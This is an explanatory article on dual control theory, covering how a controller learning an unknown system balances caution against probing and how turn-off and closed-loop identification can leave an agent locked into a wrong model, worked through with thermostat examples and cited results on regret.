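# Why agents that stop probing their environment can lock in mistaken models

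## Controlling a system while learning how it works

Dual control theory is the branch of control engineering that deals with systems whose behaviour the controller does not fully know in advance. The controller has to get good results now and also learn how the system responds so that it can get better results later, and these two goals can conflict. Engineers have studied this conflict since 1960 and economists since the early 1970s, and both have found that an agent can collect data indefinitely and still end up with a wrong model of the system it controls.

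An agent can keep learning from its data and still stay wrong forever if its actions stop producing data that could correct it. The simplest case is a thermostat wired to a heater of unknown power. Every 15 minutes, it reads the temperature, chooses a heater setting, and updates its estimate of how many degrees each notch of the dial adds. After a few unlucky readings on a draughty day, the estimate could fall to zero. The thermostat would then leave the heater off, because running it would seem pointless, and the room would stay cold, as the estimate predicts. Even with a sound statistical formula, later readings would not change the estimate, because they give no information about the heater's power while it is off.

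### The parts of the problem

The *system* is whatever the agent controls, here the room with its heater. Its state x is the distance of the temperature from the target. The agent's *action* u is the heater setting, and its *observation* is the next temperature reading. The number of degrees per notch, b, is the *unknown parameter*. The agent holds an *estimate* of b, and that estimate serves as its model: its account of how the environment responds to its actions. A *policy* is a rule that turns everything seen so far into the next action. The *cost* scores the outcome, here x² for discomfort plus r·u² for fuel. One line then describes the system:

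x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + noise

The agent knows a, the share of the current deviation that carries over into the next period. The noise, with variance σ², represents opened doors and changes in the weather. Klenske and Hennig (2015) use this system in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* as perhaps the simplest example of the problem. It makes sense for b to be the unknown because an agent can learn about a by watching but about b only by using the input, as Rantzer (2026) points out in *Minimax optimal dual control*.

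Let the agent's belief about b be a bell curve with mean m (the estimate) and variance P (the uncertainty). After each reading, Bayes' rule gives a new mean m′ and a new variance P′:

m′ = m + K·(x(t+1) − a·x(t) − m·u), with K = P·u / (σ² + P·u²)

P′ = σ²·P / (σ² + P·u²)

The term in brackets is the surprise, the gap between the reading and the prediction, and K sets how far it moves the estimate. At u = 0, K is zero and P′ equals P, so the thermostat keeps updating but learns nothing from its readings. Any other setting shrinks the variance, and a larger one shrinks it more.

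The action matters for learning here because b multiplies u. If the unknown were instead a constant draught, added to the temperature whatever the heater did, the agent would learn equally much from every setting. Control theorists say that an action has a *dual effect* when it changes both where the system goes and how well the agent will know it. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, shows that the effect can also arise when the sensor gets noisier as the state moves away from zero, because the agent then learns more by keeping the state near zero. In Corva's example, staying put yields about 0.55 nats of information (a nat is a unit like the bit) and moving two units away yields about 0.17.

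### Directing and investigating

Alexander Feldbaum, a control theorist in Moscow, introduced dual control in *Dual control theory. I* (1960) while comparing the problems of communication theory with those of automatic control. He later described it, in *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), as a combination of "trial actions of a cognitive nature" with directive ones that bring the system to the required state. *Dual control theory. II* (1960) derived the optimal algorithm in general form. *Theory of dual control* (1961) applied the theory to two systems, one that stabilised a linear object and one that searched for the lowest output of an object with a parabolic response curve.

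A single movement can help control a system and show how it works, or it can serve one purpose at the expense of the other. Rantzer's *Dual Control Revisited* gives the example of an antenna that should point at a target when the signal strength shows only how far off it is, not on which side. The controller has to turn the antenna one way and see whether the signal improves, which may briefly make it worse.

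Feldbaum's solution rests on dynamic programming, Richard Bellman's method of solving a decision problem backwards from its last step. The method needs a state that contains everything bearing on the future, and the temperature alone does not. Two thermostats in equally cold rooms should act differently if one has a sharp estimate of its heater and the other a vague one. So the belief about b joins the physical state, which becomes the triple (x, m, P). Engineers call it the *hyperstate*. Åström (2018), in *Adaptive Control*, writes out the resulting Bellman equation for the case a = 1 without a fuel charge; with both put back it reads

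V_t(x, m, P) = min over u of { (a·x + m·u)² + r·u² + P·u² + σ² + E[V_{t+1}(x′, m′, P′)] }

V_t is the lowest total cost the agent can expect from period t to the end, given the system's current state and the agent's beliefs. The first term is the next period's squared deviation if the estimate is exactly right, and r·u² is the fuel cost. The term P·u² is the squared deviation the agent should expect to add because it is uncertain how strongly its action affects the system, and it grows with both the size of the action and the uncertainty. The agent can do nothing about σ². The last term is the expected cost of all later periods, where E is the average over possible outcomes. It depends on u because the action affects both the later temperature and what the agent knows.

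### Certainty equivalence, caution and probing

Three ways of acting correspond to how much of the equation an agent takes into account. *Certainty equivalence* means acting as if the current estimate were the truth. Looking one period ahead, it ignores P and gives

u = −a·m·x / (m² + r)

*Caution* means acting less strongly because the effect of the action is uncertain. It keeps the P·u² term, which puts P into the denominator:

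u = −a·m·x / (m² + P + r)

*Probing* means taking an action other than the one that looks best now in order to get information. One-period formulas leave it out because its benefit comes entirely through V_{t+1}, the value from the next period onward.

For example, suppose the room is 4 degrees too cold, so x = −4, with a = 1, r = 0, and m, P and σ² all equal to 1.

| Rule | Setting u | Expected squared deviation next period | Variance of b afterwards |
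|---|---|---|---|
| Heater off | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| Caution | 2 | 9 | 0.20 |
| Best choice with two periods left | about 2.3 | 9.2 | 0.16 |
| Certainty equivalence | 4 | 17 | 0.06 |

A certainty-equivalent agent sets the dial to 4, which would close the gap exactly if its estimate were right. Because the estimate may well be wrong, the expected loss is as high as with the heater off. A cautious agent halves the setting, which nearly halves the expected loss. If one more period remains, the agent does best by probing, which means setting the dial slightly above the cautious level. This adds about 0.2 to the expected loss now but gives a sharper estimate for the next period. In this example, the agent would learn the most about b under certainty equivalence, although that method isn't designed for learning.

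Probing can be a slightly stronger control action rather than an obvious experiment. But in the two-period problem that Klenske and Hennig solve by sampling, the expected cost is lowest on either side of zero, so the best first action is a deliberate push in one direction or the other.

### Why the equation rarely has a usable solution

The Bellman equation above is short but very hard to solve. Klenske and Hennig show that with two periods to go, the second action is already a ratio of fourth-order polynomials in b. The cost includes the square of this action, and its expectation has no closed form. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) removes the dynamics, leaving a single unknown multiplier plus noise, but the recursion still generally has no closed-form solution. The paper also shows that the difficulty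 goes away if the expected future cost does not depend on the present action. Certainty equivalence is then optimal at that step, even though the action still changes the agent's uncertainty.

The optimal law has to be computed numerically. Åström and Helmersson did this for the case a = 1 in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (1986). Åström describes how rescaling reduces the hyperstate from three numbers to two, so that a grid of 128 by 128 points suffices, and shows results for horizons of up to 30 periods. The approach does not scale to larger systems. With three state variables and six unknown parameters, the hyperstate has 30 numbers even when the agent sees the state perfectly: three for the state, six means, and 21 variances and covariances. At 128 points per number, the grid would have about 10⁶³ cells.

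Later work has made progress by changing the problem slightly. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, replace the Gaussian noise with a discrete substitute. They prove that, with an infinite horizon and discounted costs, the equation has exactly one solution within a suitable class of functions, and that the standard iterative methods converge to it. Rantzer designs for the worst case instead of assigning probabilities to b, and obtains an explicit controller for systems with one input. This controller adds a random component to its action until it has enough data, then uses certainty equivalence alone. In a simulation, it does nothing for three steps because learning is not worthwhile in that region of the state space. It then randomises its action for one step and learns the input's effect almost immediately.

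### The controllers people build

Most working designs are approximations, and one way to sort them is by what they do about uncertainty. Ritschel (2025), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, gives a family with a single knob, ρ, which weights the value of information in the cost. For the thermostat without a fuel charge it comes to

u = −a·m·x / (m² − ρ·P)

Setting ρ = 0 gives certainty equivalence, and ρ = −1 gives the cautious rule. A positive ρ makes the agent act more strongly than its estimate alone would warrant, in order to learn. The best setting in the table, 2.3, corresponds to a ρ of about −0.7, so caution outweighs probing there. If m is zero, the formula returns u = 0 for every ρ, so no choice of ρ makes the agent probe.

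Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, measured how much that blind spot can hurt performance by simulating seven versions of a two-period problem, with 10,000 runs for each policy. In each version, a constant push drove the state away from its target. In one, the estimate of b started at zero with a variance of 0.5. Certainty equivalence, a cautious rule and two adaptive algorithms of the day all began with u = 0, and their average cost was 24.10. Starting with the best first action, u = 1.67, lowered the cost by 27 percent, to 17.60.

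The other versions give reason not to make too much of this. In the first, where the estimate started at −0.5, the cautious rule had a loss of 17.239 and the optimum 17.230, a difference too small to justify a more sophisticated controller. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute the simple rules' good performance to the short horizon and to accidental learning, since ordinary steering moved the input enough to reveal b. They distinguish *feedback* controllers, which use past measurements, from *closed-loop* controllers, which also account for future measurements. Only a closed-loop controller has a reason to probe. A feedback controller learns only what its steering happens to reveal, which may be plenty or nothing. A cautious controller is particularly at risk of the turn-off phenomenon, in which uncertainty leads it to take small actions that reveal too little to reduce the uncertainty.

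Researchers in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring, call the same conflict exploration versus exploitation. Klenske and Hennig treat dual control and Bayesian reinforcement learning as two names for one idea. In practice, though, simple methods such as a bonus for trying uncertain options can work well when a task restarts repeatedly under the same conditions. A controller in a single ongoing run cannot count on returning to an earlier state, so a careless experiment may do lasting harm. Rantzer adds that an action in control can change what the agent will be able to learn later, unlike in the standard bandit problem of choosing repeatedly among slot machines.

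### Enforcing and model lock-in

At some point a controller may stop investigating and start *enforcing*, which means acting to keep the world in the state its model and goal specify, without trying to test either. This is often right. A thermostat with a good estimate of its heater doesn't need to keep experimenting, and Rantzer's optimal policy also eventually stops experimenting. Enforcing becomes a problem when it starts while the model is still wrong in a way that enforcing won't reveal.

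*Model lock-in* is a state in which a mistaken model persists because the agent's own policy yields no evidence against it. The thermostat with its heater off is an example. The mistaken model is about how the world responds or, for some agents, what people want. This differs from value lock-in, in which one set of values governs for a very long time and can no longer be revised. An agent's confidence is not a good indicator of whether it is locked in. As Ritschel notes, the cautious rule becomes identical to certainty equivalence when the variance shrinks to zero, but the estimate can still be wrong. Engineers guard against lock-in with persistent excitation, which means keeping the inputs varied enough for the agent to estimate every unknown parameter.

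Three failures can look the same from outside because the estimate doesn't change in any of them. Suppose the heater adds 1 degree per notch but the estimate is 0, and a visitor turns the dial to 4 by hand.

If the thermostat has merely stopped probing, the visitor's turn of the dial corrects its estimate, because the thermostat can still update and lacked only an action to learn from. With P and σ² equal to 1, a single reading raises the estimate from 0 to about 0.94 on average.

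If the thermostat has stopped updating, because someone froze the estimate or because the covariance P has fallen to zero, the estimate stays the same even as the room warms up. More experiments are useless until someone repairs the learning rule, because the new evidence has no effect on the estimate.

If the thermostat also controls the fuel valve and estimates that the heater adds no warmth, it shuts the valve for good to save fuel. When the visitor turns the dial, the thermostat still updates its estimate correctly, but the room stays cold because the valve is shut. By shutting the valve, the agent has prevented any evidence against its estimate from arising. The estimate is now correct for the room with the valve shut, but it is still wrong about what the heater could have done with the valve open.

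## Why a cautious controller may stop acting

A stripped-down version of the thermostat shows how the turn-off phenomenon arises and when it lasts. Let y be the warming over one period, u the heater setting and b the number of degrees per notch:

y = b·u + noise

The controller tries to make y equal a target r (r no longer stands for the fuel charge). Its belief about b again has a mean m and a variance, here called p, and the noise has variance 1.

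### Deriving the cautious rule

For any setting u, the expected squared miss is

(m·u − r)² + p·u² + 1

As in the Bellman equation, p·u² is the penalty for acting on an uncertain b. The derivative with respect to u is 2m(m·u − r) + 2p·u, and setting it to zero gives the cautious controller:

u = m·r / (m² + p)

The cautious rule multiplies the certainty-equivalent action, r/m, by m²/(m² + p). If m² is much larger than p, the two rules barely differ. Åström (1975) points out in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications* that when the estimate is small, certainty equivalence produces very large control signals, while the cautious controller's response becomes very small.

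Suppose r = 1, m = 0.2 and p = 1. A certainty-equivalent controller sets the dial to 5, and a cautious one sets it to 0.192. Leaving out the noise, the expected squared miss is 25 for the certainty-equivalent controller, 0.96 for the cautious one and 1 with the heater off. Caution is therefore the best choice for the coming period, though only slightly better than doing nothing. But a setting of 5 would have cut the variance of b from 1 to 0.04, while the cautious setting only reduces it to 0.96.

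### How the loop closes

An observation reduces the variance from p to p/(1 + p·u²), which in the example is a drop from 1 to 0.964. This slow progress is enough if b never changes. With m held at 0.2, the variance falls to 0.1 in about 30 observations and the action climbs to 1.4, because greater certainty permits a stronger action, which then reduces the uncertainty faster.

Real heaters age, though, and engineers often represent slow change by adding a fixed amount to the variance every period. If that amount is 0.05, the variance falls from 1 to 0.964 after the observation, then rises to 1.014 after the drift. The controller ends the period more uncertain than it began, so its next action is slightly weaker.

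More uncertainty never reverses the process. An observation removes p²u²/(1 + p·u²) from the variance. Under the cautious rule for u, this reduction is less than m²r², which is 0.04 here, however large p becomes. Drift adds 0.05, so p grows by more than 0.01 every period without limit, and u tends to zero.

| Periods elapsed | Variance p | Action u | Variance that the next observation removes |
|---|---|---|---|
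| 0 | 1 | 0.192 | 0.036 |
| about 77 | 2 | 0.098 | 0.038 |
| about 810 | 10 | 0.020 | 0.040 |

Wittenmark called this runaway caution "turn-off" as early as 1971, in *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*. Åström describes the control signal staying at zero for long periods. Klenske and Hennig write that caution "can entirely prevent learning".

The inequality also shows that a system is at risk if drift adds more than m²r² to the variance each period, because the variance then keeps growing. If m is 0.3 instead of 0.2, the limit is 0.09. With the same drift, p then settles near 0.37 and the controller keeps acting at about 0.66. This fits Ritschel's guidance that turn-off usually occurs when b or the control signal is small, and that the cautious rule suits constant or nearly constant parameters but not time-varying systems in general.

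The designer assumes the value 0.05, and the variance grows by that amount whether or not b changes. A designer who overestimates the drift could therefore turn off the controller of a heater whose b is constant. Åström considers this way of modelling drift not very realistic, since it supposes that the parameters vary at random but that someone knows the statistics of their variation.

### Chance restarts

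The example held m at 0.2 for simplicity, but in the full system each reading also shifts the estimate. Wang and colleagues show that this shift is random, with a variance equal to the variance that the observation removes. For the first reading in the example, the shift has a standard deviation of 0.19, almost as large as m itself. An upward shift of that size takes the estimate to 0.39 and the next action to 0.33, and observations can then outpace the drift. A downward shift of the same size leaves both at about 0.01. Control can therefore restart by chance, or fade sooner than the table suggests.

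Restarts become less likely the longer the controller has been quiet. When p is large and r = 1, the standard deviation of the shift is close to the size of m, so each reading in effect multiplies m by a random factor that averages 1. For example, factors of 0.2 and 1.8 are equally likely, but applying both leaves 36 percent of the original estimate. Over a long run, m typically shrinks by about 19 percent per reading.

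A system with memory can escape turn-off in another way. In a real room, the deviation x from the target temperature carries over from one period to the next, and it takes the place of r in the rule. With the heater off, x wanders. Once it is well beyond 1.1 degrees, m²x² exceeds 0.05 by enough for the controller's ordinary actions to reduce its uncertainty again. This may be why turn-off often lasts a long time but not forever. It also fits the numerical solution Åström reports for the same kind of system, an integrator with an unknown gain. The optimal law there stays close to the cautious law when control errors are large, but acts more strongly than both the cautious and certainty-equivalence laws when the estimate is poor and the error is only moderate.

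Systems whose gain changes sign are an especially hard case, because a correct estimate of the gain has to pass through zero. In a simulation by Åström, the gain varied tenfold in size and changed sign at period 2,000. The dual controller had little difficulty. It began probing well before the change and jumped between caution and probing as the gain went through zero.

Many industrial systems never come near this region. In 1975, Åström reported that both simple rules had proved useful on systems with constant parameters, and that certainty-equivalence regulators had controlled real processes in the paper industry, an ore crusher and a supertanker's steering.

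### What the probing part of the cost rewards

The cautious rule has no term for the value of learning. Jacobs and Patchell (1972), in *Caution and probing in stochastic control*, concluded that a control law may need separate terms for caution and for probing. Bar-Shalom and Tse turned this into a calculation. They start from a nominal path, the course the system would follow without noise, and approximate the cost of departing from it with a second-order expansion. The expected future cost then splits into three parts:

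expected cost ≈ deterministic part + caution part + probing part

The deterministic part is the cost of the action itself plus the cost along the nominal path. The caution part is the cost added by the agent's present uncertainty and by future noise. The action can't reduce the uncertainty or the noise, but it affects how much cost they add, as when a large setting multiplies an error in b.

The probing part concerns the uncertainty that will remain when the agent makes its later decisions. With a single unknown, each later period contributes

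½ · W · P

where P is the variance the agent will still have at that point, after the measurements it expects to make, and W ≥ 0 is the weight of that variance in the cost. An action that makes those measurements more informative lowers P and so earns a credit. The credit is for better decisions later and not for knowledge as such: if W is zero, the agent gains nothing by learning.

In the first simulated problem, the deterministic part was lowest at u = 2.53, the certainty-equivalent action. As u increased, the caution part steadily rose and the probing part steadily fell, but the rise was much steeper. The total was therefore lowest at u = 1.33, a smaller action than the certainty-equivalent one, even though the total included the value of information.

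The probing part mattered most in the problem where all the simple rules stayed at u = 0. The three-part rule started with u = 2.40 and reduced the average cost to 18.70, 83 percent of the way to the optimum.

The three-part rule did badly in a problem that did not penalize the first period's deviation, so the only penalty for an early experiment was on the control effort. The best first action was 0.85, more than twice the certainty-equivalent 0.34, but the rule chose 0.08. Its cost was 0.681, as high as that of any rule in the comparison, while the optimum was 0.605. The three-part split identifies what a controller has to weigh, but the second-order expansion can get the sizes of the parts wrong.

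### Uncertainty is not a motive to investigate

The cautious controller correctly computes its uncertainty, p, and uses it in every decision, but a higher p only makes it act less. Bar-Shalom (1985), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement*, ties caution to present uncertainty and probing to the uncertainty the controller anticipates in the future. An agent that looks one period ahead accounts only for present uncertainty, so it becomes more passive as that uncertainty grows.

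An agent that does not probe deliberately still learns by accident from its ordinary steering. *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* (Tse, 1974) explains that probing should be limited because it generally raises the expected cost. A controller therefore needs a way to weigh that increase against the later benefit. *Adaptive dual control* (Wittenmark, 2002) notes that many practical designs add a probing term to the cautious rule for this purpose.

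Even an agent that plans ahead may have no reason to experiment when it is very uncertain. Corva recounts that researchers who could not solve the exact problem asked instead when probing has no benefit. One case is an agent whose actions cannot change what it will know. Tse gives the example of the standard problem with a linear system, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, in which future uncertainty adds to the cost but is the same whatever the controller does.

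A cautious controller may also stop acting because the available information may not lower the future cost. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a future cost of the form m² + λ·p, where m is the estimate and p is its variance. An observation that reduces the variance by η also raises the average value of m² by η, because the estimate will move. The expected cost therefore changes by (1 − λ)·η. At λ = 1 the two effects cancel, so information has no value at any level of uncertainty. In another example, the future cost includes only the variance above some threshold, so below it the agent gains nothing from knowing more, even though it is still uncertain.

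The turned-off controller could learn a great deal about b by acting more strongly, and that knowledge would improve its later control. It stays passive because its rule doesn't account for this benefit.

### Turned off or confidently wrong

A turned-off controller and an enforcing one can both keep a wrong model, but they fail in nearly opposite ways. Suppose the heater adds 1 degree per notch, but both controllers estimate 0.2.

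The turned-off controller has a variance of 10. It sets the dial to 0.02, and the room warms by about 0.02 degrees when the target is 1. The fault is easy to spot from the missed target and the controller's own variance. A visitor can easily repair it by setting the dial to 2 for a single period, which lowers the variance to 0.24 and raises the estimate to 0.98 on average. Even after another period's drift, the controller's next setting is about 0.78, and it then learns enough from its own actions to keep acting.

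With a variance of 0.001 and no drift, the enforcing controller has a negligible caution term, so it acts at almost full strength and sets the dial to 4.9. The visitor's experiment would move its estimate only from 0.2 to 0.203, because the controller's variance is so low that a single reading carries very little weight.

In this system, however, the controller's own forceful actions would eventually correct its estimate. The room warms by 4.9 degrees in a period when the controller predicted 1, and after about 210 such readings the estimate is halfway to the truth. Because b is the only unknown, strong actions also provide information about it. Unless something has frozen its estimate, an enforcing agent can stay wrong indefinitely only if its readings agree with its mistaken model. In that case, neither a large variance nor a surprising result reveals the error.

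## Why good performance can hide a wrong model

The thermostats so far were given the fraction of a deviation that carries over from one period to the next and had to estimate only the heater's power, so any forceful action helped them estimate it. If the carry-over is also unknown, an agent can act forcefully forever, predict each reading as well as the noise allows, and still be wrong about both the carry-over and the heater's power.

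The algebra takes one line. In the system x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + noise, let the agent follow a fixed rule u = K·x, where K is the *gain*. Then

x(t+1) = (a + b·K)·x(t) + noise

Two systems with the same value of a + b·K produce readings with the same probabilities, so no statistical method can tell them apart from those readings. Noise keeps x moving, but that doesn't help, because u always changes in proportion to x. Engineers call a + b·K the *closed loop*, and *closed-loop identification* means learning this sum without learning a and b separately. According to *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (Shirani Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis, 2018), closed-loop identification is the best one can do by watching the state under a fixed linear rule.

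### A false model with correct predictions

Let each period cost x² + u², and let the noise have variance 1. The best gain for given a and b comes from two formulas:

p = 1 + a²·p / (1 + b²·p) and K = −a·b·p / (1 + b²·p)

Here p is the average cost per period under the best rule. An agent that believes a = 1 and b = 1 solves p² = p + 1, which gives p = 1.618 and K = −0.618. The agent expects a closed-loop coefficient of 1 − 0.618 = 0.382 and an average cost of 1.618 per period.

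In truth, a = 0.382 and b = 0. The duct has come off the heating unit, so its output goes outdoors, and the room drifts back towards the target by itself. Under the agent's rule, the closed loop is 0.382 + 0·(−0.618), which is again 0.382. The temperature therefore behaves exactly as the agent expects, and the agent wrongly believes its own actions are bringing the room back to the target.

The cost also matches. The variance of x is 1/(1 − 0.382²) = 1.171, and the control effort adds 0.382 times as much, for a total of 1.618. With the unit off, the cost would be only 1.171. The agent's cost is 38 percent higher than that in every period, but nothing in its records looks wrong.

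Turning the unit off for a while would expose the error. If a draught has left the room 5 degrees too cold and the unit stays off, the agent predicts that the room will still be 5 degrees too cold in the next period, but it will be only about 1.9 degrees too cold, a gap of three standard deviations. When the temperature is off by a more ordinary amount, the evidence builds more slowly, but after twenty periods it typically favours the true model by a factor of about 90.

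The agent has no reason to run this test, because its model predicts that the test would add a lot to the total cost. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) uses an identity that gives the cost added by any departure from a system's best rule. For this system, choosing u instead of K·x adds (1 + b²·p)·(u − K·x)² to the expected total cost. By the agent's model, leaving the unit off for one period adds exactly x², or 25 in the cold room, but it would actually reduce the total cost by about 9.5.

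### Other worlds with the same readings

The agent's readings fit every system on the line a = 0.382 + 0.618·b. Its cost is 1.618 in all of these systems, but the lowest achievable cost differs from one system to another.

| True a | True b | Lowest possible cost | Agent's overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.618 | none |
| 0.691 | 0.5 | 1.528 | 6% |
| 0.382 | 0 | 1.171 | 38% |
| 0 | −0.618 | 1.000 | 62% |

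In the last row, the unit works backwards. The room's deviations would not persist at all if the agent did nothing, and the agent's own actions create the 0.382 that it takes as a sign of success.

The loss can be much larger than this. In the world with the loose duct, an agent that believed a = 2 and b = 1 would choose K = −1.618. It too would correctly predict a closed loop of 0.382. It would also correctly predict its cost of 4.236 per period, which is more than three and a half times the cost of doing nothing.

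None of these surviving models predicts a cost below the best achievable one. Each model predicts correctly when the agent follows the rule that is best under that model, so the predicted cost is the actual cost, which can't be lower than the true optimum. Polderman (1986), in *On the Necessity of Identifying the True Parameter in Adaptive LQ Control*, proves this as a lemma, and Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, conclude that ordinary least-squares estimation tends towards models with too high an optimal cost. An agent with an overoptimistic model can learn from results that are worse than it expected, but an agent with a pessimistic model gets the poor results it expected, so they don't reveal the error.

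A careful Bayesian agent would at least know that its knowledge was incomplete. Suppose it starts with independent beliefs about a and b, each with variance 1, and then follows u = −0.618·x forever. The readings determine a − 0.618·b, but the variance of b falls only to 0.72 and stays there. A certainty-equivalent rule ignores that variance. An agent that began with a small variance, from overconfidence or an earlier mistake, would not have even this warning.

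This result predates the linear examples. In *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, Borkar and Varaiya (1979) studied systems that jump between states with unknown probabilities, controlled by an agent that always acts on the most likely model from a finite list. They showed that the estimate converges to a model whose transition probabilities match the true ones under the rule the agent ends up using, but not necessarily under any other rule. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) describes the same problem in deep reinforcement learning, where an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment can end up with one that is self-consistent but suboptimal. Mandl introduced a condition in 1974 that rules this out, but it fails even for a choice among slot machines.

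Learners can arrive at wrong models on their own. *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (2022) describes how the gain settles as the estimates settle, and exploration stops.

### Invisible errors and harmless errors

An *invisible error* is an error in the agent's model that data gathered under its current policy cannot reveal. A *harmless error* is one that does not worsen the agent's decisions. The agent with the loose duct has an invisible error that isn't harmless. But many wrong models lead to the same actions as a correct one, and in those cases the agent doesn't need the correct model.

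*A note on the structure of two subsets of the parameter space* (Polderman, 1986) compares *desirable* models, which yield the truly optimal gain, with *possible* models, whose predictions hold up under their own best rule. Both sets are large. With one state and one input, each is a curve in the plane of a and b, and the paper shows that in general both are smooth surfaces. But if the matrix A, the many-state version of a, is invertible, the two sets meet only at the true system. In that case, if an agent's own data cannot refute its model and the model yields the truly optimal gain, the model must be right. Polderman concluded that dropping the demand for a true model doesn't make the problem easier, despite having expected that it would.

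This result assumes that control effort carries a cost. Write r for the weight on u², which was 1 above. An invisible error shifts b by some amount Δ and a by −K·Δ, so that a + b·K stays the same. Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, derives how the best gain responds to such a shift. In the one-state case, for a small Δ,

change in best gain = −Δ · p·f / (r + b²·p), where f = a·r / (r + b²·p)

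Here f is the closed-loop coefficient under the best rule. The error is harmless if f is zero, which happens in two cases. One is a = 0, when deviations vanish by themselves and the best action is to do nothing. The other is r = 0, when control effort is not penalized.

When r = 0, the best rule is K = −a/b, which cancels the whole deviation in one step and depends only on the ratio of a to b. Suppose a = 1 and b = 2, but the agent believes a = 3 and b = 6. It still sets K = −0.5, which is optimal, so its mistake doesn't raise the cost above the minimum of 1. The agent will never find out that it overestimates both numbers threefold.

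Harmful errors also show up when control effort is not penalised. The agent with the loose duct would then choose K = −1 and predict that nothing carries over to the next period, but it would see 38 percent carry over. Campi and Kumar (1996), in *Optimal Adaptive Control of an LQG System*, recount an early result of this kind by Becker, Kumar and Wei, who found that when a controller minimises only the variance of the output, its estimates can converge to false values while the resulting control is still optimal.

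Liu turned the distinction into a general condition. *Controller identifiability* holds if every change to the model that is invisible under optimal feedback also leaves the optimal gain unchanged to first order. Liu proves that if this condition holds and the model's matrices depend linearly on the unknowns, up to a constant, sufficiently small invisible changes don't alter the gain at all. Vignola and colleagues restate the condition as a requirement that every invisible direction of change be harmless in terms of cost, so that it also covers free control.

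One system can have both harmful and harmless invisible changes. In an example by Liu, the agent uses u = −0.3·x₁, where x₁ is the first of two states. One invisible change adds s to the effect of the input on x₁ and 0.3·s to the carry-over of x₁. This change is harmful because it alters the best gain. Another adds the terms s·u and 0.3·s·x₁ to the second state, and these cancel under the agent's rule. Cancelling them is also best for the second state, so the optimal rule is the same for every s and the agent loses nothing by not knowing s.

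Such luck is limited in systems with many states. Let n be the number of states and m the number of inputs. If the objective penalizes every input, Liu's condition allows at most m·(n − rank A) independent invisible directions. When A is invertible, this limit is zero, so the agent can learn every unknown from ordinary operation. Vignola and colleagues show that each unpenalized input direction allows up to m more.

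The test case is a pole balanced on a cart, with four states and one motor. When control effort carries no penalty, the agent needs to know the ratio between a push's effects on the cart's speed and the pole's speed, which is fixed by the pole's length. It doesn't need to know the motor's strength. In simulations over 700,000 steps, losses grew slowly for an agent that knew the ratio, in line with the theory, and visibly faster for one that had to estimate it.

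### What the ignorance costs over time

*Regret* is an agent's total cost minus the total cost of the best rule for the true system. The loose-duct agent's regret grows by 0.447 every period, reaching about 447 after 1,000 periods. An agent that learns can do much better, and how much better depends on whether its ordinary operation provides the information it needs.

Suppose the agent's ordinary movements help it estimate the gain. After t periods, the squared error of the estimate is then roughly proportional to 1/t, and so is the expected loss in the next period. The total loss over T periods therefore grows like log T. Now suppose only deliberate test movements help, and the agent adds movements of variance δ² throughout. These movements add a loss of about δ²·T. They leave a squared error of about 1/(δ²·T), and acting on that estimate for T periods adds a loss of about 1/δ². Smaller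 movements reduce the first loss but increase the second. The two are equal at δ² = 1/√T, where each is about √T.

Liu studies worst-case regret in a small neighbourhood that shrinks around a known system as T grows, and proves that the best achievable growth rate depends on controller identifiability. If the condition holds there, the best achievable regret grows like log T, or stays bounded if the best gain does not respond to the unknowns at first order. If the condition fails, it grows like √T. The method that achieves log T estimates only the visible part of the model. In Liu's simulation over 16,384 steps, the invisible part had a size of about 0.05. The model's total error levelled off near that value, while the controller's error kept falling.

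The method of Vignola and colleagues does not require a known system to start from. Their agent begins with a gain that keeps the system stable and adds random movements to it during a short warm-up, whose length is proportional to log T. After that it is certainty-equivalent, re-estimating the model at regular intervals from its own data without adding further tests. If the state or the estimates leave preset bounds, it returns to the initial gain permanently. If controller identifiability holds at the true system, the expected regret is at most C·log²(5T), where C does not depend on T. One logarithm comes from adding up the terms as described above, and the other from the confidence the proof needs in the estimates. When T rises from a million to a hundred million, this bound less than doubles, while √T grows tenfold.

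The warm-up has to bring the estimate close to the truth because controller identifiability applies only near the true system. It doesn't help an agent that starts with a very wrong model and never tests it.

The same paper shows how badly things can go near a system where the condition fails. It has two states. A quarter of the second state feeds into the first in the next period, and the input pushes the second state by u and the first by θ·u. The unknown θ lies between −0.05 and 0.05. If θ is zero, any input only disturbs the second state, so the best action is to do nothing, and an agent that does nothing learns nothing about θ. If θ is slightly positive or slightly negative, the best action is a small push in one direction or in the opposite one, but pushes that small barely reveal the sign of θ. For every policy, including random ones, some θ in this range gives an expected regret of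 at least

0.00036·√T / (1 + r) − 2.4

for all T from 10,000 upwards. The constant is tiny. Even with r = 0, the bound stays below zero until T reaches about 44 million. What the result settles is the rate of growth, and it shows that free control alone is not enough to keep regret low.

Removing θ = 0 from the family does not weaken the bound, even though every remaining system satisfies controller identifiability. The constant C in the log-squared guarantee is finite for each of these systems but grows without limit as θ approaches zero. An agent can therefore be very slow to learn a system that meets the condition.

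A more basic problem with using the condition as a safeguard is that an agent generally can't check it before learning, because it refers to the true system. Prior knowledge sometimes solves this. For example, an agent that already knows b can work out a from the closed loop, but such knowledge has to come from outside the loop.

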